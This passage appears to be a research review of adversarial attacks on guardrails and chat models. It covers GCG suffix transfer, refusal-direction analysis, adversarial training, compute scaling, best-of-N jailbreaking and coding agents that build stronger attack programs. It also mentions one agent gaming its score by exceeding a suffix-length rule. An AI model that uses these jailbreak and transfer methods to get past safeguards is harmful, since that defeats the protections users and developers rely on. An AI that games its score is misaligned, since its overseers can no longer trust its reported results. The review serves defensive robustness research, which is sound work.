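The larger Qwen3Guard models missed fewer harmful requests, both altered and unaltered. The alterations lowered the scores of the smallest and the largest model by the same seven points, so size improved the classifier in general without making it more robust to altered text. In the YuFeng family, the drop shrank with size, from 19 points to 11. The larger Llama Guard missed more altered and unaltered requests and flagged fewer harmless ones, which suggests that it simply has a higher threshold for labeling a request unsafe.

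Training data can matter more than model size. Oblakov and colleagues trained their own guardrail, with 0.6 billion parameters, on altered text. It missed 13% of the altered harmful requests, fewer than any other model in the table, but it also flagged 13% of the altered harmless ones. An early version was trained on a keyboard-layout change that treated a few letters differently from the test, and it missed 67.5% of the test requests with that change. After the researchers matched the training version of the change to the test version and rebalanced the training data, the guardrail missed 12.5%. Translation systems had shown similarly narrow protection years earlier, when training on one kind of typo did little against another. In further rounds of training, the guardrail repeatedly flagged more harmless requests when it caught more altered harmful ones.

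*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports that smaller guardrails beat larger ones in two families. Llama Guard 3 had an overall accuracy of 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion, but the smaller model also blocked 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger one. Most of the prompts were harmful, so a guardrail that blocks more of everything gets a better score. The result for Google's ShieldGemma is more convincing because the smaller model caught 45% of harmful prompts and the larger one 32%, while both allowed about 95% of harmless ones.

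More important, Young found that Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts with new wording, many of which presented a request as business or research. The real drop may be smaller, since some of the new prompts are hard to call harmful, such as one asking what protects against social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information). Two guardrails also answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 11% and 14% of cases, which an ordinary classifier can't do.

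Larger classifiers also did no better in a mathematical test. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) draws boxes around the internal representations of harmful texts and checks whether a classifier would flag every point inside. Classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters all failed this check for every box. As with the boxes around synonyms, the points a classifier misses may not correspond to any real text, so attackers may not be able to exploit them.

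None of these studies ran a search such as TextFooler against the larger guardrails. They show that size alone doesn't make a guardrail reliable on altered or reworded prompts, but repeating the 2025 experiment on large guardrails would be more informative.

### Which methods survived

The old character and synonym attacks still work, without modification, on systems that resemble their original targets. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tests its detector of attacks on text classifiers against TextFooler, PWWS and BAE from TextAttack. It leaves out character attacks on the grounds that spelling checkers often stop them. That is true of simple typos, but spelling checkers aren't designed for unusual Unicode, and the guardrails Hackett and colleagues tested let through most prompts with character changes.

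Against chat models, HotFlip's estimate was useful only for shortlisting candidate tokens. The attack also had to score those candidates exactly, search over all positions and use a new objective. GBDA's blending of tokens failed even with the new objective, although it had cut BERT's accuracy to nearly zero. Zou and colleagues noted that attacking a chat model is almost trivial if the attacker can feed it blends directly, but a user can only type real tokens, and the blends usually don't match any.

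GCG's gibberish also looks like an attack, a weakness that synonym attacks were designed to avoid. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a small guardrail, caught all 60 harmful prompts with GCG-style noise added but, at the same setting, none of 60 prompts from an attack that restructures the request. One of GCG's developers also spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each request that the suffixes had failed to get past GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

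## Measurements of transfer between models

Zou and colleagues had no access to GPT-3.5's weights, so they searched for suffixes on other models and found some that also worked on GPT-3.5. This is transfer in the strict sense, in which the same text works on a second model. People also use the word for two other results. A researcher may run the same search program on the second model and find a new text, which shows only that the method is general. Or a suffix may work on the same model with a different request, which makes it universal. Neither result implies strict transfer, because a general method may need a new text for each model, and a universal suffix may fail on every other model.

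### Altered texts on other classifiers

TextFooler worked on all three film-review classifiers that Jin and colleagues attacked (a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT). To test transfer, they took the altered reviews that had fooled one classifier and gave them to the other two without further changes. They did the same with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for the inference task, using BERT and two older networks, InferSent and ESIM.

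| Collection | Built on | Tested on | Accuracy, unaltered texts | Accuracy, transferred texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Convolutional network | LSTM | 89.8% | 84.9% |
| IMDB | Convolutional network | BERT | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| IMDB | LSTM | Convolutional network | 89.2% | 74.9% |
| IMDB | LSTM | BERT | 90.9% | 87.9% |
| IMDB | BERT | Convolutional network | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| IMDB | BERT | LSTM | 89.8% | 85.1% |
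| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM | 86.5% | 62.7% |
| SNLI | InferSent | BERT | 89.4% | 67.7% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent | 84.3% | 49.4% |
| SNLI | ESIM | BERT | 89.4% | 59.3% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent | 84.3% | 58.2% |
| SNLI | BERT | ESIM | 86.5% | 54.6% |

Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 14.3 points on IMDB and by 21.7 to 34.9 points on SNLI. Reviews that had reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 0% barely lowered BERT's.

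Part of the apparent transfer on SNLI is probably mislabeling, because the sentences are only about eight words long and one bad synonym can change the right answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid is running" becoming "a girl is running". If the first sentence mentions only a kid, the new sentence no longer follows from it, and every model that gives the new correct answer is marked wrong. Human judges also kept the original label less often for altered SNLI pairs than for altered film reviews.

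Jin and colleagues also concluded that adversarial texts built to fool BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best. Their figures hardly support this, because only one of the four other models, ESIM, did worse on texts built to fool BERT than on texts built to fool a third model.

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) used transfer to attack Google's Perspective, whose weights they didn't have. They trained their own classifier on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions and ran HotFlip against it. They then trained a second network to imitate HotFlip by predicting which character to change and what to change it to. This network needed about five changes per comment, roughly as many as HotFlip, but ran 19 to 39 times faster because it didn't have to search.

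Researchers altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier scored them below 0.5, then sent them to Perspective. Perspective's average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments fell below 0.7, the threshold for "toxic". Many of these may only have moved into the "uncertain" range, which extends down to 0.3. In a separate check, people called 87.6% of altered toxic comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones, so the meaning had survived.

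This is better evidence of a practical danger than of transfer between unrelated models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had released the Wikipedia comments, so the two classifiers may have learned from similar data. Gil and colleagues also didn't try random typos on Perspective, and misspelling the insults at random might have achieved some of the 42%.

Hackett and colleagues tried to transfer only one part of an attack, the ranking of words by importance. They computed the ranking on a guardrail whose weights they had and used it to attack one they could only query. In one comparison, this ranking raised the success rate on 78 jailbreaks from 11.54% to 12.82%, or from nine successes to ten. Ten successes in 78 are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 22%, so one extra success doesn't show that the ranking transferred.

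### What GCG achieved on commercial models

Zou and colleagues built two suffixes using a pair of Vicuna models, and a third using the same pair plus two models from Guanaco, another open family. They tested the suffixes on 388 harmful requests that the search had not used, so a suffix had to work on new requests as well as transfer to new models to succeed.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
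|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

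The rates in the last row allow four attempts per request. The best single short suffix succeeded on GPT-3.5 about half as often. PaLM-2 was scored even more leniently, because Zou and colleagues checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. Still, one text produced using small open models clearly transferred to GPT-3.5, raising the success rate from 1.8% to 47.4%, while there was almost no transfer to Claude 2.

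Longer searches didn't always improve transfer. In one 500-step run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the suffix kept improving slightly against the models used in the search. The suffix was apparently becoming too specialised to those models. Joining the three suffixes raised success against GPT-3.5 but lowered it against GPT-4, which more often failed to parse the longer prompt and responded with a request for clarification.

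Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 was easy to attack because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. In research on images, attacks transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. The table gives this explanation only mixed support. The better Vicuna suffix worked equally often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Adding the Guanaco models to the search also raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, a far larger gain than on GPT-3.5.

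This experiment is probably the basis for the claim that jailbreaks from small open models "transferred straight to frontier systems", which appears in the description of a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast interview, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. The guest, Matt Fredrikson, is one of GCG's developers. If he meant this work, the frontier systems were those of 2023, and success ranged from 2.1% to 86.6% depending on the system.

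### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the GCG experiment on 13 open models. They used the same three combinations of source models as Zou and colleagues and built three suffixes on each. They measured

change in success rate = success with the suffix − success without it,

and counted negative values as zero. Llama Guard judged the answers in place of a search for refusal phrases. There were 25 requests, so each one is worth four percentage points.

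The suffixes transferred to some models, such as MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B, and failed on others. The average change was zero for Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes built on Llama 2 7B didn't reliably work on Llama 2 13B, or vice versa, although both come from the same developer. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

Meade and colleagues attribute the pattern to the type of safety training. The developers of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had used preference optimisation, which compares possible answers and makes the better one more likely. Other models had only learned to imitate example answers. To test this explanation, Meade and colleagues took the version of Llama 2 without safety training and trained it to imitate the finished chat model's answers. The copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests,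 almost as few as the original. Yet GCG broke the copy within a few steps, while the original was much harder to attack, so a model can evidently learn to refuse plain requests without learning to resist an attack.

The experiment is less informative about transfer to and from the most robust models, because the search often failed to find suffixes that worked even on the models they were built on. Suffixes built on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 points on average, which is three successes in 75 attempts. Meade and colleagues built three more suffixes on the two Llama 2 models together, and two of these drew no harmful answer from either model. When Meade and colleagues reran Zou and colleagues' test of a universal suffix on Llama 2 7B, their results differed substantially from the original and varied widely between suffixes.

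The paper's title is misleading, because many of the suffixes were universal in the older sense of working on many inputs. On models trained only by imitation, they worked on new requests from AdvBench and on requests about hate speech, fraud and controversial topics. On the four models the paper examines most closely, the suffixes did better on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search. They were much less successful on one other collection, but its examples include a question about which country the Dutch live in, which has no harmful answer.

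In the journal version, which has a new title, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) make the more careful claim that the suffixes "are not consistently transferable". The original paper had already said that suffixes that transfer to the robust models might exist.

Other results support the softer wording. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) built suffixes on Vicuna and tried them on Mistral, another open model. Suffixes built for a single request succeeded 51% of the time, and one built for many requests succeeded on 88% of those requests and 87% of new ones. These rates may be too high, because the test counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Further training that used Mistral's answers to adapt the suffixes added only four or five percentage points.

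*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* contradicts Meade and colleagues more directly, reporting that suffixes transfer even when the search uses only one model and one request. Its attack, IRIS, gives the search a second goal, weakening the model's internal signal for refusing. Its suffixes succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 86% to GPT-4o mini and 76% to GPT-4o. The poor transfer in the earlier experiments was therefore at least partly due to GCG's objective.

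### Why a suffix carries over

That internal signal also helps explain why a suffix works on some requests and not on others. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers average the activations for harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and call the result the refusal direction. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

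Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used GCG to build 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four models. They defined a suffix's push as

push = a · v − a′ · v,

where v is the refusal direction, a is the activations for the request alone and a′ is the activations with the suffix added. The products a · v and a′ · v measure how far the activations lie along the refusal direction.

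Suppose a model refuses whenever this value is above 2. All the numbers here are invented, and real models have no such sharp limit.

| Request | Value alone | With a suffix that pushes by 5 | With a suffix that pushes by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1, answers | 4, refuses |
| B | 3 | −2, answers | 1, answers |

The stronger suffix works on both requests, and both suffixes work on request B. Ball and colleagues found this pattern in real models, where some suffixes worked on many requests and some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes. A few suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. Shifts at right angles to the refusal direction mattered less, and how much less depended on the model.

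A suffix's success on a new request was only weakly related to how similar that request was in meaning to the one used to find the suffix. Across 990,000 combinations of suffix and new request per model, this similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. A developer therefore can't assume that a suffix found with a request about fraud threatens only requests about fraud.

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse. They describe Llama 3.2 as the better aligned of the two, so a suffix may need to be stronger to work on it. But Qwen was also the most vulnerable to its own suffixes, so it may just be easier to jailbreak. Building suffixes on a model that is hard to jailbreak doesn't reliably make them transfer, as the failures with Llama 2 showed.

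*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examines what makes two models share weaknesses. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They collected ten answers to each prompt from each model and scored them with StrongREJECT's judge. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as its average score over the ten answers, and its success as the highest of the ten scores.

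They measured the similarity of two models on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others whose activations were closest to it in each model, and then calculated

similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on either list.

If the lists share 50 neighbours, they contain 150 different prompts in total, and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure doesn't depend on how either model handles harmful requests.

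In general, the more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so defenders can't rely on their model being different from the attacker's. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more alike. They trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which corresponds to sharing about 59 of 100 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, and so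 did new GCG suffixes built on the student.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experiment changed one of the models. It also gives some support to Zou and colleagues' suspicion about Vicuna and ChatGPT. But similarity rose quickly and levelled off early in training, and transfer didn't follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

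The imitation of Llama 2 is a counterexample. Meade and colleagues included it among 21 sources of suffixes, and almost nothing transferred to the original Llama 2 7B, probably because few suffixes from any source work on that model. Similarity helps an attack exploit a weakness that both models have, but training the imitation on harmless or ordinary answers doesn't create a new weakness in the original.

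Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not merely safety training that fails to generalise. The difference Meade and colleagues found between kinds of safety training suggests that both matter. Two models may represent a jailbreak the same way but differ in how strongly they tend to refuse it.

### Readable jailbreaks and gibberish

One would expect jailbreaks in ordinary language to transfer better than gibberish, because every capable chat model can follow the story in a role-play prompt. A gibberish suffix relies on how one model responds to particular tokens, and another model may split the same characters into different tokens.

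The suffixes transferred better than this reasoning suggests, possibly because they aren't pure gibberish. Zou and colleagues found that part of one suffix could be read as an instruction to restate the request and begin by agreeing, which was roughly the goal of the search. They had the impression that suffixes built on several models and requests were more often partly readable. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offers a related hypothesis. Inside GPT-2, triggers that produced racist text lay close to real racist sentences, so the model may have processed the apparent nonsense as if it had that meaning. Another model that had learned similar meanings might then react the same way.

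Image attacks are a useful contrast with text attacks because they change pixels rather than words. Carlini and colleagues made altered images that worked every time on the models they attacked. But *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*, which tested more than 40 models that accept pictures, found that image jailbreaks that transfer are "extremely difficult to obtain". An attack can evidently be very strong on one model without transferring to others.

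The 20-model experiment used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts rather than suffixes optimized against one of the models, and many of the prompts transferred between models. This fits the expectation that jailbreaks in ordinary language transfer better than gibberish. However, none of these experiments compared the two on the same pairs of models, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

In reports on newer models, a "universal" jailbreak is usually one that works for many requests to one system. CNAS (2026), a policy research centre in Washington, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks with tools within days. These cases show that testers could find a new attack on each model, but they are not evidence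 that the text used on one model would work on the other.

### What a defender can infer

Attacks can transfer between chat models, as they did between earlier text models, but it is hard to predict whether they will transfer between a particular pair. Requests with GCG's suffixes succeeded far more often than the same requests without them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1, but no more often on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Transfer between film-review classifiers had also varied, with losses from under one point to 14. A shared developer or model family is also a weak guide, since suffixes failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2 while others transferred from Vicuna to Google's PaLM-2.

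A borrowed attack is therefore more informative when it works than when it fails. If it works, the developer has found a real weakness that an attacker without access to the weights could also find. If it fails, the attack may have been weak from the start, or the developer may have tried too few requests. Zero successes in 25 independent attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%. A published suffix may also fail today only because a company has blocked that particular string. Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publication and expected their examples to stop working.

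A test of transfer is more informative if the attack first succeeds on its source model and the tester also sends the requests without the attack. Even then, the test measures only the attacks tried. An attacker with open models can build many suffixes and needs only one that works. If each suffix had a 5% chance of transferring, independently of the others, 50 suffixes would give a 92% chance that at least one did. To find out how robust a model is, a developer has to attack that model directly, as with any other defence.

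Keeping a model's weights secret also protects it less than it appears to. An attacker can collect a service's answers to thousands of harmless questions, train an open model on them and search for jailbreaks on that model. The questions wouldn't look suspicious to the service. Angell and colleagues therefore recommend separate guardrails, which a developer can update without retraining the chat model. They didn't test whether attacks on guardrails transfer. An attacker could try to imitate a guardrail in the same way, as Gil and colleagues did with a classifier of their own.

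## Experiments on cost and on repeated rounds of attack and repair

A developer can retrain a guardrail on every attack that gets past it, and attackers can then look for new attacks that work. Researchers have run this cycle with human attackers and measured how much work each round took. Others have measured how an attack's success grows with the number of attempts or the computing power used.

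### Three rounds against an offensive-language filter

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowd workers to write offensive messages that a classifier would label safe. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries at each point. The first classifier was a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia discussions. In each round, the researchers collected 1,000 messages that had fooled the classifier and retrained it on most of them.

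The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Workers had to change how they wrote. When they had no classifier to beat, 18.2% of their offensive messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 1.2% in the third round.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of offensive messages a classifier flagged with the share of flagged messages that were offensive. The last column is for a classifier trained on 3,000 offensive messages that workers wrote without having to fool a classifier.

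| Test messages | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Ordinary offensive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |

The zeros are by design, because each round kept only messages that had fooled both the original classifier and the latest one. Training on attacks helped far more against the later rounds than training on ordinary offensive messages did, but it also caused more false alarms. On the Wikipedia comments, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 85% to 71%.

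Dinan and colleagues then let workers reply within a conversation, and the average score against the third-round classifier rose to 2.89. In one conversation, someone who cooked only occasionally said they preferred reading, and the worker replied that reading the menu didn't count. The classifier processed each message alone, so more rounds of single messages could not have trained it to detect that insult. The researchers had to give it the conversation as well, which raised the F1 score on such replies from 59.0 to 66.4.

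### Longer contests over inference

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds on the inference task. Workers read a passage and wrote a sentence that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, trying to make the classifier pick the wrong label. Other people checked that the writer's label was right.

| Round | Classifier | Confirmed errors | Average tries | Seconds per confirmed error |
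|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3, Wikipedia passages | RoBERTa | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 |
| 3, all passages | RoBERTa | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 |

The jump between the first two rounds is a poor measure of what retraining achieved, because Nie and colleagues also switched to a stronger model and raised the limit on tries from five to ten, which by itself increases the average number of tries. The fairest comparison is between the Wikipedia passages in rounds 2 and 3, where the error rate fell by about one percentage point and workers needed one more try.

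Training on earlier rounds also helped little on later ones. BERT was the target only in the first round, so its scores on the later test sets are a reasonable check of this. With ordinary training data, it labeled 28.8% of the round 3 examples correctly. Adding round 1 data raised this to 29.3%, and adding round 2 data raised it to 33.4%, about the same as guessing. Only round 3's own training data made a large difference, raising accuracy to 46.1%.

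Three rounds may be too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on a smaller problem, with only ten passages. Workers fooled the retrained classifier less and less often, while their success against a fixed classifier hardly changed. On a test set written by experts, ordinary training examples gave the best results for the first four rounds. After all 20 rounds, the classifier trained on attacks made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. Its accuracy was 84.4%, well below the 93.2% for people, and it did no better than the others on two outside datasets.

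### Minutes to find a failure

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a classifier that would almost never fail. It screened sentences that a language model had written to continue a story, and had to reject any in which a character was injured. They trained it on failures that contractors found by hand, on GPT-3 paraphrases of those failures, and on failures that contractors found with a tool. The tool highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, much as a synonym attack does, but a person made the choice.

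| Time to find one failure | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed, to 44 minutes, though that figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). The tool then cut the time to 26 minutes, only six more than contractors had needed at the start. Most of the examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so training had fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

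An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement. Among 100,033 new passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. Ziegler and colleagues could set a threshold strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless passages because a story generator can try another sentence. A guardrail that blocked a quarter of harmless questions would be useless. The attack times also depend on who is attacking, as the researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors did.

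### Attack and defence compute

Human attackers are too slow and too varied for precise measurements of how much effort an attack takes, so *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used automated attacks. The researchers turned Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion) into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam and judging film reviews. They attacked these classifiers with GCG, random suffixes, and BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time.

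Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably safer. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%, but on spam, one model was easier to fool than another with one-fiftieth as many parameters. Attack compute had a much more regular effect than model size. For every attack and model size, the success rate rose smoothly as the attack used more compute.

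On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for all model sizes. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each example took more to process.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means

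attack compute = c × (defence compute)ˢ,

where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. If s is 1, an attacker has to double their spending whenever the defender does. For Pythia on the spam task, s was below 1 at every model size, so attackers could keep up by spending less than twice as much.

As an invented example, suppose s is 0.6 for both a small model and a large one, and the large model's line is five times as high.

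| Defence compute | Attack compute, small model | Attack compute, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 100 | 16 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 315 |

A defender who stays with the small model and raises spending from 10 to 100 makes the attack only four times as expensive. If the defender also moves to the large model, the attack's cost rises about twentyfold, from 4 to 79. The paper therefore concludes that attackers were ahead on every model tested but that defenders might win in the long run. The lines for larger models were higher, and if that continues, a developer who keeps moving to larger models could get ahead.

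The long-run prediction needs some caution because it extends a trend far beyond models of 12 billion parameters, and because part of the defender's advantage comes from the attacker having to run a bigger model at every step. The two compute budgets are also hard to compare, since a developer runs adversarial training once, while GCG ran separately on each text. An attacker using a universal suffix would also need to run the search only once.

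The protection also had a limit familiar from the work of Dinan and colleagues. Classifiers trained against GCG's suffixes also resisted BEAST's suffixes, but none kept much of their protection when GCG put its tokens at the start of the text instead of the end.

### Paying for defence at answer time

Adversarial training takes extra compute before release. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the developer can also use extra compute after release by letting it reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini more robust to attacks. Forty people attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. The researchers then tried the successful prompts from each level on the other four.

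| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers had to do twice as much work at the highest level of reasoning as at the lowest, about the same gain as Ziegler and colleagues got from adversarial training. The result for each level is based on only 20 successful prompts, and the middle three levels are practically equal.

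The effect was much stronger when the rules were clear, because more reasoning can't settle a question that the rules leave open. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage where the attacker tried to induce a wrong answer. For any fixed attack budget, the attacker's success rate approached zero as reasoning increased. But with harmful requests from StrongREJECT, an attacking language model usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often rewrote the request as an innocent question whose answer was still relevant to the original. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to the judge, which compared answers with the original request, and doubt that the model broke its own rules.

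Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same split in open models. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, while Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests whatever the limit. But when they measured robustness to harmful requests by checking the reasoning itself for harmful text, it fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning got longer, so longer reasoning can make a service less safe if users can see the reasoning.

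Adversarial training and extra reasoning may work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, such as those that have had adversarial training.

### What ten thousand attempts buy

The simplest way for an attacker to spend more is to make more attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 159 harmful requests and checked the apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the unaltered requests on a single try. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 altered copies and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, a run with up to 100 copies cost $9 and had a 50% success rate.

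Hughes and colleagues fitted these results with a power law,

−log(success rate) = a × N⁻ᵇ,

where N is the number of attempts. A line through the two results for Claude gives b ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 3.2, which implies about 63% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Each tenfold increase in effort roughly halves the left-hand side, so the attacker pays more and more for each extra percentage point. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text.

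*Escaping Alignment* disputes the power law. It attributes the shape of the curve to differences between requests, and finds that the exponent drifts as N grows. Suppose half the requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half on 0.01%. The overall success rate is 5% after one attempt, about 50% after 100 and 82% after 10,000. The curve flattens because only the hard requests remain after 100 attempts. The paper's own model, fitted to at most 100 attempts, predicted the results at 10,000.

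The disagreement matters to anyone who forecasts from such a curve, but under both accounts, individual requests may differ widely from the average. If an attack needs 100 attempts to succeed on half the requests, some may take two attempts and others 10,000.

### Agents that improve the attacks

Each of these curves applies to a particular attack, and a better attack moves the whole curve. *Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents could develop better attacks. The researchers gave coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published attacks and asked them for a search program that would outperform those attacks within a fixed compute budget. The agent wrote a program, read its score and tried again, about 100 times.

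The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open guardrail model from OpenAI. The agent developed its programs on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best program got 80% of these past the guardrail, and the best one from a separate run got 75%. With the same compute, the best published attack got 47.5% past. The published attack had done better than the agent's programs on the request used for development, so it seems to have overfitted to that request.

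In a second experiment, the agents practised on a task with no harmful content, making three small models output random strings of tokens. The resulting programs attacked Meta SecAlign, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues had already broken. The best programs succeeded with all 50 prompt injections against the 70-billion-parameter version, while the best earlier method succeeded with 82%, even after its settings were tuned automatically. None of the three practice models was from the same family as the target.

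The agents made most of their gains by combining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings. Their few new ideas concerned how to restart a stuck search. Opus 4.6 did far worse without the library, reaching a best loss of 2.12 on the practice task, compared with 0.12 with the library. Late in one run it also began to game the score, for example by using a longer suffix than the rules allowed, which didn't help on the test requests.

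*Claudini* argues that a defence should at least survive this kind of automated attack before anyone believes the claims made for it. That seems reasonable for open models, where automation would make adaptive attacks, which outsiders rarely had time for, much less work to run. However, the programs need the target's weights, so the results provide little evidence about the cost of attacking a commercial service directly.

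### Cost or success rate

When every system fails eventually, the effort needed to break it is more informative than the attack's success rate. A success rate near 100% after unlimited effort can't distinguish a classifier that contractors beat in 20 minutes from one that takes them 44 minutes. A success rate at a stated budget is one point on a curve of success against effort, and the rest of the curve shows what an attacker with a larger or smaller budget could do.

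A single cost figure has problems of its own. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) estimates the expected number of attempts until the first success as

(M + 1) / (k + 1),

where k of M recorded attempts succeeded. Four successes in 99 attempts give 100/5, or 20. The paper reports the median over requests that succeeded at least once, which leaves out the ones the model resisted best. It also warns that attempts count as separate only if something varies between them, and recommends checking how many of the answers differ.

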